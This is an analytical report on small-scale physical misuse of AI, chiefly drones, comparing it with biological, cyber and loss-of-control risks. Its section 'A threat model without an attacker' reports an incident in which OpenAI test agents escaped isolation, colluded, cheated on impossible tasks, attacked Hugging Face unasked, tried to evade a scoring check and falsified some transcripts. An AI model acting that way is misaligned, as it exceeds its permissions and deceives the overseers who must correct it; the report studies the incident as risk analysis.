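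Even with a consistent key, risk matrices have a deeper problem. Their scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. High severity may be a thousand times worse than low severity, but it gets only three times the score. A matrix can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "high" likelihood starts at 10% a year and "low" ends at 1%, while "low" severity means fewer than 10 casualties and "medium" means 10 to 100. An event with an 11% chance of one casualty scores 3 × 1 = 3. An event with a 0.9% chance of 90 casualties scores only 1 × 2 = 2, although its expected harm is about seven times larger (0.81 casualties a year against 0.11).

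Matrices also hide small harms when they are designed for large ones. The Combating Terrorism Center describes one department's use of the Pentagon's method, which multiplies a probability from 1 to 4 by a consequence from 1 to 4. The example of a "minor" consequence, scored 1, is the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors. Almost any small-scale misuse would also score 1 for consequence, so its total could not exceed 4 out of 16 even if it happened every week.

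The defence analyst Michael Mazarr, whom the review quotes, complains that colour-coded verdicts such as "moderate risk" encourage leaders to close their minds, because they hide the assumptions behind them. Righetti and Boulanin partly anticipate this criticism by accepting that the assessment is subjective and recommending that people with different interests make it together and explain their reasons.

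### Asking experts

Structured expert judgement makes some of these opinions easier to inspect. The best-known exercise on AI and crime is a two-day workshop held in February 2019 with 14 academics, 10 people from government, police and defence, and 7 from private companies. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) reports how the 31 participants ranked 18 kinds of crime that AI might make possible over the next 15 years.

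Small groups rated each crime on four criteria: harm to victims, profit to the criminal (which could mean terror as well as money), how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. They placed notes on a grid with few spaces at the extremes, which forced them to decide which crimes really stood out. The organisers then calculated:

score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

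Taking the smaller sum means that a crime ranks high only if it is both feasible and damaging. Fake audio and video ranked highest. Of the six crimes in the highest group, only terrorist use of driverless vehicles was intended to hurt people directly, and the participants thought ordinary barriers could stop it fairly easily. Autonomous attack drones and military robots were in the middle group. The participants rated the drones as very harmful but thought physical protection would often work. Small burglary robots and AI-assisted stalking were in the lowest group.

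The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because it predates modern chatbots and most of the war in Ukraine, but its treatment of stalking is still instructive. The participants rated stalking's harm low because it affects one victim at a time and doesn't scale, though they accepted that it can be extremely damaging. A method that scores crimes higher when they scale will put most small-scale physical misuse near the bottom, regardless of the total harm across many victims. The score also leaves out how many people want to commit a crime and what they would do instead. For a terrorist, harm and profit are nearly the same, so adding them counts one quality twice.

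In a much larger exercise in late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks, rated as one category, had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, virtually tied for the highest. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 26.8% of the experts included this category, a larger share than for any other risk.

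These results are hard to apply to small devices. The category combines malicious software, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so nobody can separate out the part that concerns drones. The experts gave it a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued, but "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An attack with 50 casualties would rank two levels lower on the scale. Saeri and colleagues also say their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

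Experts would be more useful for small-scale misuse if asked to estimate the terms of the formula. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. To check that a reviewer was paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plenty of evidence. An expert on drone attacks by aggrieved individuals would have much less evidence and might not notice a false number.

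### Why averages mislead

Even a perfect record of past attacks might give a poor estimate of h, because the harm from terrorism is heavy-tailed. Most attacks kill few people or none, and a few kill so many that they dominate the total. In the conflict data on drones, two attacks caused about 40% of the deaths.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks of all kinds from 1968 through 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the death tolls fit a power law, in which the probability of x deaths is proportional to 1 ÷ x^2.4. Under this law, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about one twenty-fifth as common as those that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about one twenty-fifth as common as those that kill at least 100. If death tolls followed a bell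 curve instead, such large attacks would be practically impossible.

With an exponent of 2.4, the distribution has a finite average but infinite variance, so the average of past attacks converges extremely slowly as more attacks are counted. In this model, half of the attacks that kill at least ten people kill no more than about 16, but the average death toll is 35. The exponent is uncertain by 0.1 either way, which alone means the average could be anywhere from 30 to 43.

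Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September 2001 during those 40 years, even though they removed that attack from the data before fitting their models. The 2001 attack was therefore not an outlier relative to the other attacks. The range is wide even though their database is far larger than any that exists for drones, so estimates for drone attacks would probably be even less certain. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch warned in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) that models with thin tails would dramatically underestimate future casualties.

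An invented example shows how this affects h. Suppose that 99% of successful attacks hurt one person and 1% hurt 200, so the true average is about 3, as in the earlier example. An analyst with data on 20 past attacks has an 82% chance of seeing no large one, in which case they will estimate the average at 1. If the 20 include one large attack, the estimate will be about 11. Neither estimate is close to the true average, and a single new large attack will make the estimate jump even though the underlying risk hasn't changed.

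Murray and colleagues admit that their method probably underestimates the total risk when harm is heavy-tailed, and suggest modelling extreme events separately. Classifying small-scale attacks by their results would also keep the average harm low by definition, because any attack that killed enough people would no longer count as small-scale and would drop out of the data. It is better to classify attacks by actor and method and include every outcome. The power law may not apply to small-scale misuse, because it describes all terrorist attacks together, including large bombs, and there must be some limit to the harm a small device can do.

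The number of attempts can be as uneven as the harm. The Combating Terrorism Center's review describes "self-exciting" models, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. High-casualty vehicle attacks seem to have inspired copycats, though a study of clusters of suicide attacks found no clear evidence of the same effect. If drone attacks also inspire copycats, a long quiet period would be a poor predictor of the months after the first widely publicised success, when the number of attempts (a) could be several times its usual value.

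## Could small devices cause mass casualties?

Small devices could cause mass casualties if someone launched thousands of them without a pilot for each one. A state with drone factories might manage this. No non-state group has come close, and one that tried would have to buy, store, assemble and test so many devices that somebody would probably notice.

At the average death toll in Haugstvedt's data on armed groups, it would take roughly 1,300 drone attacks to kill 1,000 people, or 2,100 if the two deadliest attacks are excluded. Both figures exceed the number of attacks recorded in the data over 18 years. A handful of drones is far less deadly than a weapon of mass destruction, although a large attack on civilians could be much deadlier than the average, since many of the recorded attacks targeted military forces.

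### The argument behind "Slaughterbots"

The best-known case for alarm is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that premiered at UN weapons talks in Geneva in November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with a production company and funding from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an executive presents tiny drones that find and kill particular people, and unknown attackers then use them against politicians and students. The drones are computer-generated, but according to Russell (2022), many of his AI colleagues thought the executive's presentation was real.

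Russell set out the reasoning in that article and in an interview with Crowder (2017). It has six premises:

1. Autonomous weapons need no scientific breakthrough. They are easier to build than self-driving cars because a weapon that fails half the time is still useful.
2. They need no human supervision, so a few people could launch any number of them.
3. Mass production would make them very cheap.
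4. They would be selective, able to pick out people by sex, age or ethnicity.
5. No effective defence exists against large numbers of them.
6. Once armies buy them in bulk, non-state actors will get them too.

Russell concludes that they will become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The second premise matters most, because of how the harm from one attack grows:

expected deaths = devices launched × share that work × deaths per working device

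If each device needs a human pilot, the number of devices can't grow much faster than the number of trained people willing to take part. Removing the pilots removes that limit, so the number can grow with the budget. Russell compares this to Google, which serves a billion customers without employing a billion people.

But Russell also told Crowder that someone with only a few dozen devices "may as well have human pilots", who would be more effective for the time being. He thought autonomy became necessary only with tens of thousands of devices. His argument therefore has little bearing on a cell with five drones, though a beginner might still want software to help with flying.

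### Scharre's reply and the rejoinder

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind its policy on autonomous weapons, replied in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he says the film works as propaganda but is "very much science fiction". He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and thought it was too late to stop them. He objected to four other assumptions, calling them "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered in January 2018, in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints at length.

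| Assumption that Scharre disputed | Rejoinder by Russell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Small anti-personnel drones are already in mass production, and an arms race will make them smaller and cheaper |
| No effective defences exist | By the end of the Blitz, British defences were at most 1.5% effective, even less than at the beginning |
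| Governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists | The drones would probably cost less than an AK-47, and the Islamic State could have afforded millions |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Autonomy lets a small number of people launch almost unlimited numbers |

Neither side is entirely convincing on defences. The Blitz lasted about nine months, so it shows that defences can lag behind a threat, but not that they will never catch up. Scharre said that every military technology has a countermeasure and that chicken wire could stop the film's drones. Chicken wire may protect a building, but nobody can cover a whole city with it. Russell made a similar point to Crowder about defensive drones, which would have to be stationed almost everywhere an attack might come.

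The rejoinder about the Islamic State depends on price. The group's estimated budget for 2015 was $2 billion, so "millions" of weapons would have to cost less than $1,000 each, even if it bought nothing else. The rejoinder also depends on the weapons being "available on the black market", which Scharre doubted. But he was too confident that governments would keep such weapons from violent groups, because some governments deliberately supply such groups, as Iran has supplied the Houthis.

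The last reply is overstated. Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but someone still has to pay for the devices, prepare them and bring them within range.

In his closing contribution to *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted more non-state drone attacks, on a larger scale and with greater autonomy, but thought it unlikely that such groups would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. By then, both sides expected terrorists to have crude autonomous drones and disagreed mainly about how many.

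### What states have done since 2022

The war in Ukraine has strengthened the premise about mass production more than any other premise. A presidential adviser said Ukrainian manufacturers could make over five million small attack drones a year, the Kyiv Independent reports. A pilot normally steers these first-person-view drones through a camera, and Ukraine builds them for the battlefield. Producing drones in enormous numbers, one of the obstacles Scharre doubted governments would overcome, is therefore no longer hypothetical. His claim that no government has built tiny drones for mass killing still holds.

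The premise about feasibility has also held up well. In 2017, Russia's ambassador told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have fielded a drone that selected which people to kill without human input. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) says that nobody had independently verified the claim, but that the necessary technology undoubtedly exists.

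Drone prices have fallen, but not to the level in the film. Its executive claims that $25 million of drones could wipe out half a city. For a city of a million people, that is $50 per death, or $25 per drone if half of them fail and each of the others kills one person. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the drones that Ukraine used in its most famous drone attack cost around $2,000 each. At that price, $25 million would buy 12,500 drones.

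That attack, Operation Spiderweb, is the best test so far of what a determined state can do with small drones. On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine used 117 of them against four Russian military airfields. In *June 1, 2025*, the service claimed that the attack destroyed 41 aircraft and caused more than $7 billion in damage. CEPA, a policy institute, cites open-source estimates of at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged. Even the lower figure is about one aircraft destroyed or damaged for every five drones, using hardware that cost roughly $234,000 in total.

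The hardware was probably a small part of the cost. The operation took 18 months to prepare, with personnel working in several Russian regions. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky also said it involved a "corresponding number of drone operators". If so, a country with some of the world's most experienced drone units still used about one operator per drone. This fits Russell's view that autonomy becomes necessary only with many more drones, but it also means Spiderweb is not an example of what he fears. The targets were parked aircraft, so the attack provides little evidence about casualties.

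Horowitz concludes in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that almost any state or militant group could now carry out cheap precision strikes. This is plausible for a strike with a few drones, but few militant groups could manage an attack like Spider's Web, which would require good intelligence, more than a hundred operators and a year and a half without a serious leak.

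The evidence on defences is mixed. Defenders intercepted more than a third of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data, a far higher share than in the Blitz comparison, but most of those defenders were armies and navies. Spiderweb succeeded against military airfields, and most civilian sites have less protection.

### What non-state groups have done

Non-state groups have learned from the war in Ukraine, though they have not matched its scale. The Islamic State's early drones caused alarm but little serious damage, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, which argues that new technology and expertise have since made small drones far deadlier. Peterson (2026) writes in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* that tactics and technologies from Ukraine have already appeared in Myanmar, Colombia, Mexico and several parts of the Middle East.

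Scharre's prediction of more and larger attacks has come true. At Mosul in 2016, an American general counted 12 Islamic State drones overhead at one point, and Hamas used more than 100 on 7 October 2023. Scharre's prediction of greater autonomy is harder to check, because the records rarely show what software a drone ran. No non-state group has carried out the kind of attack shown in *Slaughterbots*, although nine years is a short time and Russell's warning depends partly on weapons that armies have yet to buy in bulk.

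*Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) finds that non-state actors can get the parts and expertise for a minimal autonomous weapon, but that such weapons are often fragile and individually have little effect on a modern military. Russell's first premise can therefore be right about a single crude device without implying that a terrorist group could field ten thousand reliable ones.

### Can terrorists use many drones at once?

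*A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) is more cautious than either Russell or Horowitz about terrorist attacks with many drones. It lists precision, publicity, less risk to the attackers and the potential for mass casualties as advantages for a terrorist group, and the skills required, a steep learning curve and the risk of failure as drawbacks. The assessment is theoretical, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

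In a shorter article, *Swarming Terror* (2022), Kallenborn and colleagues explain that buying drones is easier than flying many at once. A terrorist could order 50 online but would not have "50 hands to fly them", because most cells have only a handful of members. The article cites an estimate that a pilot's performance drops sharply beyond about four drones at once. By that estimate, a cell of five could handle about 20 drones if every member were a trained pilot.

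Software could in principle remove this limit, but Kallenborn and colleagues expect such software to require capabilities well beyond those needed for ordinary drones. Without it, they consider a large attack difficult for small groups and "all but impossible" for a lone attacker. The most likely users are militant groups in the Middle East that already have drone programmes, such as the Houthis and Hezbollah.

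Even a capable group might prefer another weapon. Affordable drones carry only small payloads, and Kallenborn and colleagues ask why terrorists would not use a truck bomb instead, as in Oklahoma City in 1995. A group that only wanted to kill as many people as possible would have little reason to choose drones, but one that also wanted publicity might choose them because, according to HSToday, news reports about "killer cartel swarms" would themselves be valuable to the attackers.

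### Why large numbers leave traces

Someone who buys a thousand drones is easier to notice than a hobbyist who buys one. Kallenborn and colleagues list mass purchases and experiments with drones among the warning signs that police and sellers could watch for. Paying for that many drones also leaves financial records, and storing them takes space, where a landlord or neighbours may notice them.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each device has a chance q of alerting somebody at some point before an attack. If these chances are independent, then for n devices:

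chance that somebody notices = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that any one device exposes the plot, is one in a thousand, ten devices have a 1% chance of exposing it. A thousand have a 63% chance, and ten thousand will almost certainly expose it. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but one informer can give away the whole stock. People who notice something odd also may not call the police. Even so, a plan that is fairly safe with two drones could be very likely to be discovered with two thousand.

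Labour also grows with the number of devices. If each device takes two hours to assemble and check, one person could finish ten in a weekend, but ten thousand would take ten people a year. Each extra worker might talk, make a mistake or lose their nerve. More devices also mean more accidents, and a fire or an injury can attract the authorities' attention.

Testing may be the hardest step to hide. One working device is poor evidence that a thousand will work together, so a group would need bigger trials, which are easier to see and hear.

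Russell largely agrees. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that no agency could find everyone who makes a few drones, but that inspectors could detect covert mass production. He worries that, without a ban, factories will make these weapons legally and swarms will become as easy to get as assault rifles. A buyer of finished weapons would skip the assembly and much of the testing, and so leave fewer traces. Groups that hold territory or have a state sponsor already have less to fear from discovery. Traces therefore offer the most protection against cells and lone attackers in countries at peace, and they would offer less if finished weapons came on the market.

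### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, argues that some drone swarms should legally count as weapons of mass destruction, but only those that are armed and fully autonomous. He defines a swarm narrowly, as drones that share information and change their behaviour in response. If people direct many drones, or set their actions beforehand, he calls them "drones en masse".

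Existing definitions of weapons of mass destruction don't settle whether armed autonomous swarms qualify. Kallenborn cites a review that found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, so they give no guidance on new types. Others use the amount of destruction, which would include the hijacked airliners of 11 September 2001. Kallenborn instead relies on two features of these swarms: their harm can grow past any threshold, and they can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

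In an article for the Modern War Institute, he supports the first point with Intel's drone displays, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. This is weak evidence because, if display drones follow a preplanned routine, they are drones en masse by his own definition and don't have to find or recognise anyone.

In his second point, Kallenborn fears these weapons because they are indiscriminate, whereas Russell fears them because they are selective. Both could be partly right, because software might sort people by appearance and still mistake a farmer's rake for a rifle. But better software could reduce such mistakes, so Kallenborn is wrong to call the weapons "inherently" indiscriminate. Landmines can't recognise civilians either, yet they are usually classed as conventional weapons.

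If the swarms were labeled weapons of mass destruction, existing treaties would ban them from the seabed and from orbit. The label could also affect decisions about war. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17% of Americans thought the United States should be involved militarily in Syria, but 63% supported involvement if Syria used chemical weapons on its people.

The label "weapon of mass destruction" would be misleading for small-scale misuse. It would apply to two armed autonomous drones that share information, even if they could kill only a few people. Kallenborn seems aware of the problem, since he writes that a two-drone attack on a military base in wartime probably should not justify intervention, while ten thousand drones sent against civilians might. That distinction depends on the number of drones and the target rather than the type of weapon. The label would also miss most known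 attacks by non-state groups, which appear to have used drones that people flew or programmed in advance.

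## How does the threat compare with biological, cyber and loss-of-control scenarios?

A single act of small-scale physical misuse could kill far fewer people than a biological attack or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts harmfully and its operators cannot correct or stop it. Such misuse is also much rarer than AI-assisted cyberattacks. But it requires only small, free models or an ordinary chatbot, and even a minor attack can have large political effects. Its rank among the four threats depends on whether they are prioritized by worst case, expected harm or the chance of prevention.

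The comparison is slightly unfair because the four labels describe different things. "Biological" and "cyber" refer to the means, "loss of control" to who acts, and "small-scale" to the size of the result. The worst case for small-scale physical misuse is therefore low partly by definition. Even without that size limit, it would probably stay low for most non-state groups, because preparing thousands of devices is expensive and hard to hide.

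The entries below are rough judgements. Those on worst cases are the least certain, because nothing of the kind has happened with AI.

| | Small-scale physical | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Tens of deaths, perhaps hundreds | Millions of deaths | Huge economic damage, some deaths | Disputed, up to human extinction |
| Likely frequency | Dozens of known cases with AI as adviser, no confirmed device that chose its own target | Very rare | Constant and rising | Several minor incidents in 2026 |
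| Who is capable | Armed groups, cartels, some cells and individuals | States, perhaps a few skilled teams | States, criminals, increasingly the less skilled | No attacker needed, only an organisation running capable agents |
| Limits besides knowledge | Equipment, testing, access, nerve | Laboratory, materials, manual skill | The target's defences | Permissions, containment, monitoring |
| Does harm copy itself? | No | Yes, if contagious | Sometimes | Potentially |
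| How soon defenders notice | At once, sometimes during preparation | Possibly weeks later | Often quickly, for now | Uncertain, as agents may falsify records |
| Models that matter | Small vision models, ordinary chatbots | Frontier and specialist models | Frontier first, open ones months later | Frontier agents |
| Evidence | Fair on drones, poor on AI | One large trial, with older models | Good and changing fast | One detailed investigation, nothing on the worst case |

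### The trial with 153 novices

The main worry about AI and biology is that a chatbot could teach a beginner to do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to both the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

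Participants had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without technical instruction, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

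The trial was a weak test because it had so few successes. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The raw result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The chatbot group did better on other measures, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks and a lead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

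Participants' opinions were an unreliable measure of how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, the people without chatbots became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with chatbots became less impressed. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, presumably because some things are easier to learn by watching somebody's hands than by reading.

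The results are weaker evidence about current models. Some participants failed because the chatbots gave them wrong answers, particularly when a task required analysing genetic sequences. Models have improved greatly since the trial, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialist systems make far fewer such errors. Users have also had more practice than the four hours of training that participants received. The difficulty of the manual work has probably changed less. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, and replacing it would require a new trial with current models.

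But the trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a novice who passed all five tasks would still have been a long way from making a weapon.

The trial is relevant to devices because it measures the gap between good advice and a physical result, which nobody has measured for drones. The gap is probably smaller for drones, since an attacker can buy a finished drone but not a finished pathogen.

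Motive limits biological attacks as well. CSIS observes that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in causing mass casualties with pathogens, partly because a disease could kill their own supporters. It considers nihilists and apocalyptic cults the bigger danger, but most of them lack the means to carry out such an attack. Aum Shinrikyo, which had many scientists, was a partial exception.

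### Cyberattacks and the speed of change

In cyber, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates by September 2026, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

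Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These attacks had apparently been increasing for weeks while the public evidence still suggested otherwise. The delay would probably be longer for AI-assisted drones, because there are far fewer incidents and no single agency collects reports of them.

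The NCSC attributed the rise largely to automated hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The agency found no new kinds of weakness. The software works faster than a human attacker, searches exhaustively and costs little to run, but it is noisy and so easy to detect until someone designs a quieter version. Established good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. This fits the expectation in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

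AI has mainly raised the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula. Attempts are much easier to multiply in cyberattacks than in attacks with physical devices. A program can try thousands of targets overnight, and the attacker loses almost nothing when one attempt fails, whereas an attacker whose drone attack fails may lose the drone and go to prison.

AI is also becoming more likely to succeed at each attempted break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Only in April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

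AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took just over five hours and used about $50 of computing. Even if attacking a real company cost ten times as much, many criminals could afford it.

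They would first need access to such a model without its safeguards, which open-weight models could eventually provide. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trail closed ones in cyber by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that lag held, an open model would match the December result between April and July 2027. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

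For now, states seem to be behind most cyber attacks on essential services. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about three-quarters had links to states. The remaining incidents, roughly 50, had criminal, other or unknown origins. By contrast, most known plotters of small-scale physical misuse in countries at peace were not working for a state.

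### A threat model without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

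OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 later joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their assignments. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

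Every element of a threat actor model needs a different meaning here, and intent is the hardest to redefine. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face and gained nothing from damaging it, so asking who would want to attack the company would never have identified them. It is more useful to ask which conditions, combined with which kinds of training, make an agent pursue its task by forbidden means. In this case, an impossible task was apparently one such condition.

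In a loss-of-control scenario, skill is the model's capability, and resources are the computing power, network access and permissions that its operator provides. Opportunity depends on how well the operator contains and monitors the model. Alternatives are the permitted ways to finish the task. If the task is impossible, the only alternative is to admit failure.

Loss-of-control incidents may also be more correlated than attacks by people. If 1,000 extremists each have a 1% chance of attempting an attack in a year, there will be about ten attempts, probably at different times and places. A thousand copies of one model share the same training, so whatever leads one to misbehave may affect hundreds at once. In that case, the average number of incidents per year is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

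The threat of prison cannot deter a model, but its developer can recreate the situation, change one condition and run it again, which no one can do with a terrorist. METR wants future investigations to use this advantage. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

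METR's investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents, so the agents' records were not fully trustworthy either.

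Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means, Martin reported in September. One investigator of the OpenAI incident calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

That seems right about the agents' willingness to cooperate against their operator's wishes. The incident is much weaker evidence that they could escape human control for good. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR doesn't know why they ended when they did. The agents also spent days trying to evade a check on their work that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. Predicting a catastrophe from this incident requires assumptions about future models that no past incident can confirm.

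### Harm that copies itself

Each drone in an attack has to come from somewhere, and someone has to prepare it. If an attacker launches 20% more devices, the harm rises by roughly 20%. A contagious disease behaves differently, because the victims spread it. If each infected person infects R others on average, and R is below 1, then:

total infections from one case = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If each case infects 0.5 other people on average (R = 0.5), one case leads to an average of two infections in all, including the first. At R = 0.9, it leads to ten. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until people become immune or change their behaviour. At R = 2, the tenth round of transmission alone would cause about 1,000 new infections. A small change in the pathogen can therefore turn a local outbreak into an epidemic without any further work by the attacker.

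Early detection matters more when the harm can keep growing. If cases in an outbreak double every five days, a delay of 30 days multiplies them by 64. Doctors may take weeks to realise that an outbreak is deliberate, if they realise it at all. People notice a drone attack immediately, and the harm from that device is usually over by then.

Malicious software can also spread from computer to computer, and an AI agent with enough access could in principle start copies of itself. This ability to spread or self-copy is the strongest reason to treat the other three scenarios as a different class of risk from small devices.

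The contrast has exceptions. Some biological agents, such as anthrax, rarely pass from person to person, so an attack with them is more like a bombing than an epidemic. Many cyberattacks do not spread by themselves either. Although each drone attack needs its own device, people can copy the software for free and imitate the attacker.

Small-scale physical misuse is harder to scale up than cyber misuse, but so is the protection against it. Defenders can repair millions of computers by copying one software update, provided the owners install it, while a barrier protects only the building it surrounds.

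### Why a small attack can have large effects

Comparing the threats by death toll could miss the purpose of terrorism. CSIS argues that an attack's psychological toll often matters more than its tactical effect, and that terrorists often hope to provoke governments or communities into a self-defeating response. Fishman similarly argues that the AK-47 changed the world through many individual shootings, while nuclear weapons changed it through the scale of their destruction. By his reasoning, AI could have strategic consequences without making violence larger, because it could open up new ways to apply pressure where it matters most.

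The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 killed two people and set off a world war. Several of the known drone cases also involved political leaders, including the failed attacks on the Venezuelan president and the Iraqi prime minister and the alleged Belgian plot. If one such attack succeeded in a tense country, the immediate death toll would be a very poor measure of the damage.

Still, most assassinations don't start wars as the one in 1914 did, and that assassin needed only a pistol. The other three risks can have political effects too. A failed biological attack could cause panic, and a cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week might force a minister to resign. Counting political effects therefore raises the estimated harm from all four risks. The increase is probably largest for small-scale physical misuse in proportion to its death toll, because that toll is so low.

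Frequency matters too. A country might treat one drone attack as an aberration, but a dozen in a year could change how people use public space, even if few of them killed anyone. Nobody has measured this effect for drones, so analysts can't put it in a formula, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on death counts.

### Cases that cross the categories

The main limit on physical misuse is that an attacker has to obtain machines one by one. A cyberattack that took over a fleet of robots would largely remove that limit, because a single flaw could expose every robot of the same model. The maker might also be able to repair or disable the whole fleet at once, so the outcome would depend on who acted first. If anyone were hurt, the incident would be both a cyberattack and a physical attack.

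CSIS calls the use of AI and drones against sites that hold chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials "an immediate risk". A small device could cause great harm at such a site, because most of the damage would come from the materials held there. CSIS does not estimate how likely such an attack is, and these sites tend to be better guarded than most buildings.

If an AI agent controlling a machine injured someone without any human intending it, this would be small-scale loss of control rather than misuse. The Hugging Face incident also crossed categories, since it was a cyberattack with no human attacker. An analyst who adds up the four risks should record the cause and the type of harm separately to avoid counting some incidents twice.

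### Which risk should come first?

The order changes with the standard:

| Standard | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible case | Loss of control, then biological | Small-scale physical |
| Number of known incidents involving AI | Cyber | Biological |
| Known deaths linked to AI | Small-scale physical | Unclear, for lack of counts |
| Expected harm, if catastrophe is at all likely | Loss of control or biological | Small-scale physical |
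| Ease of preventing the cases seen so far | Cyber | Unclear |

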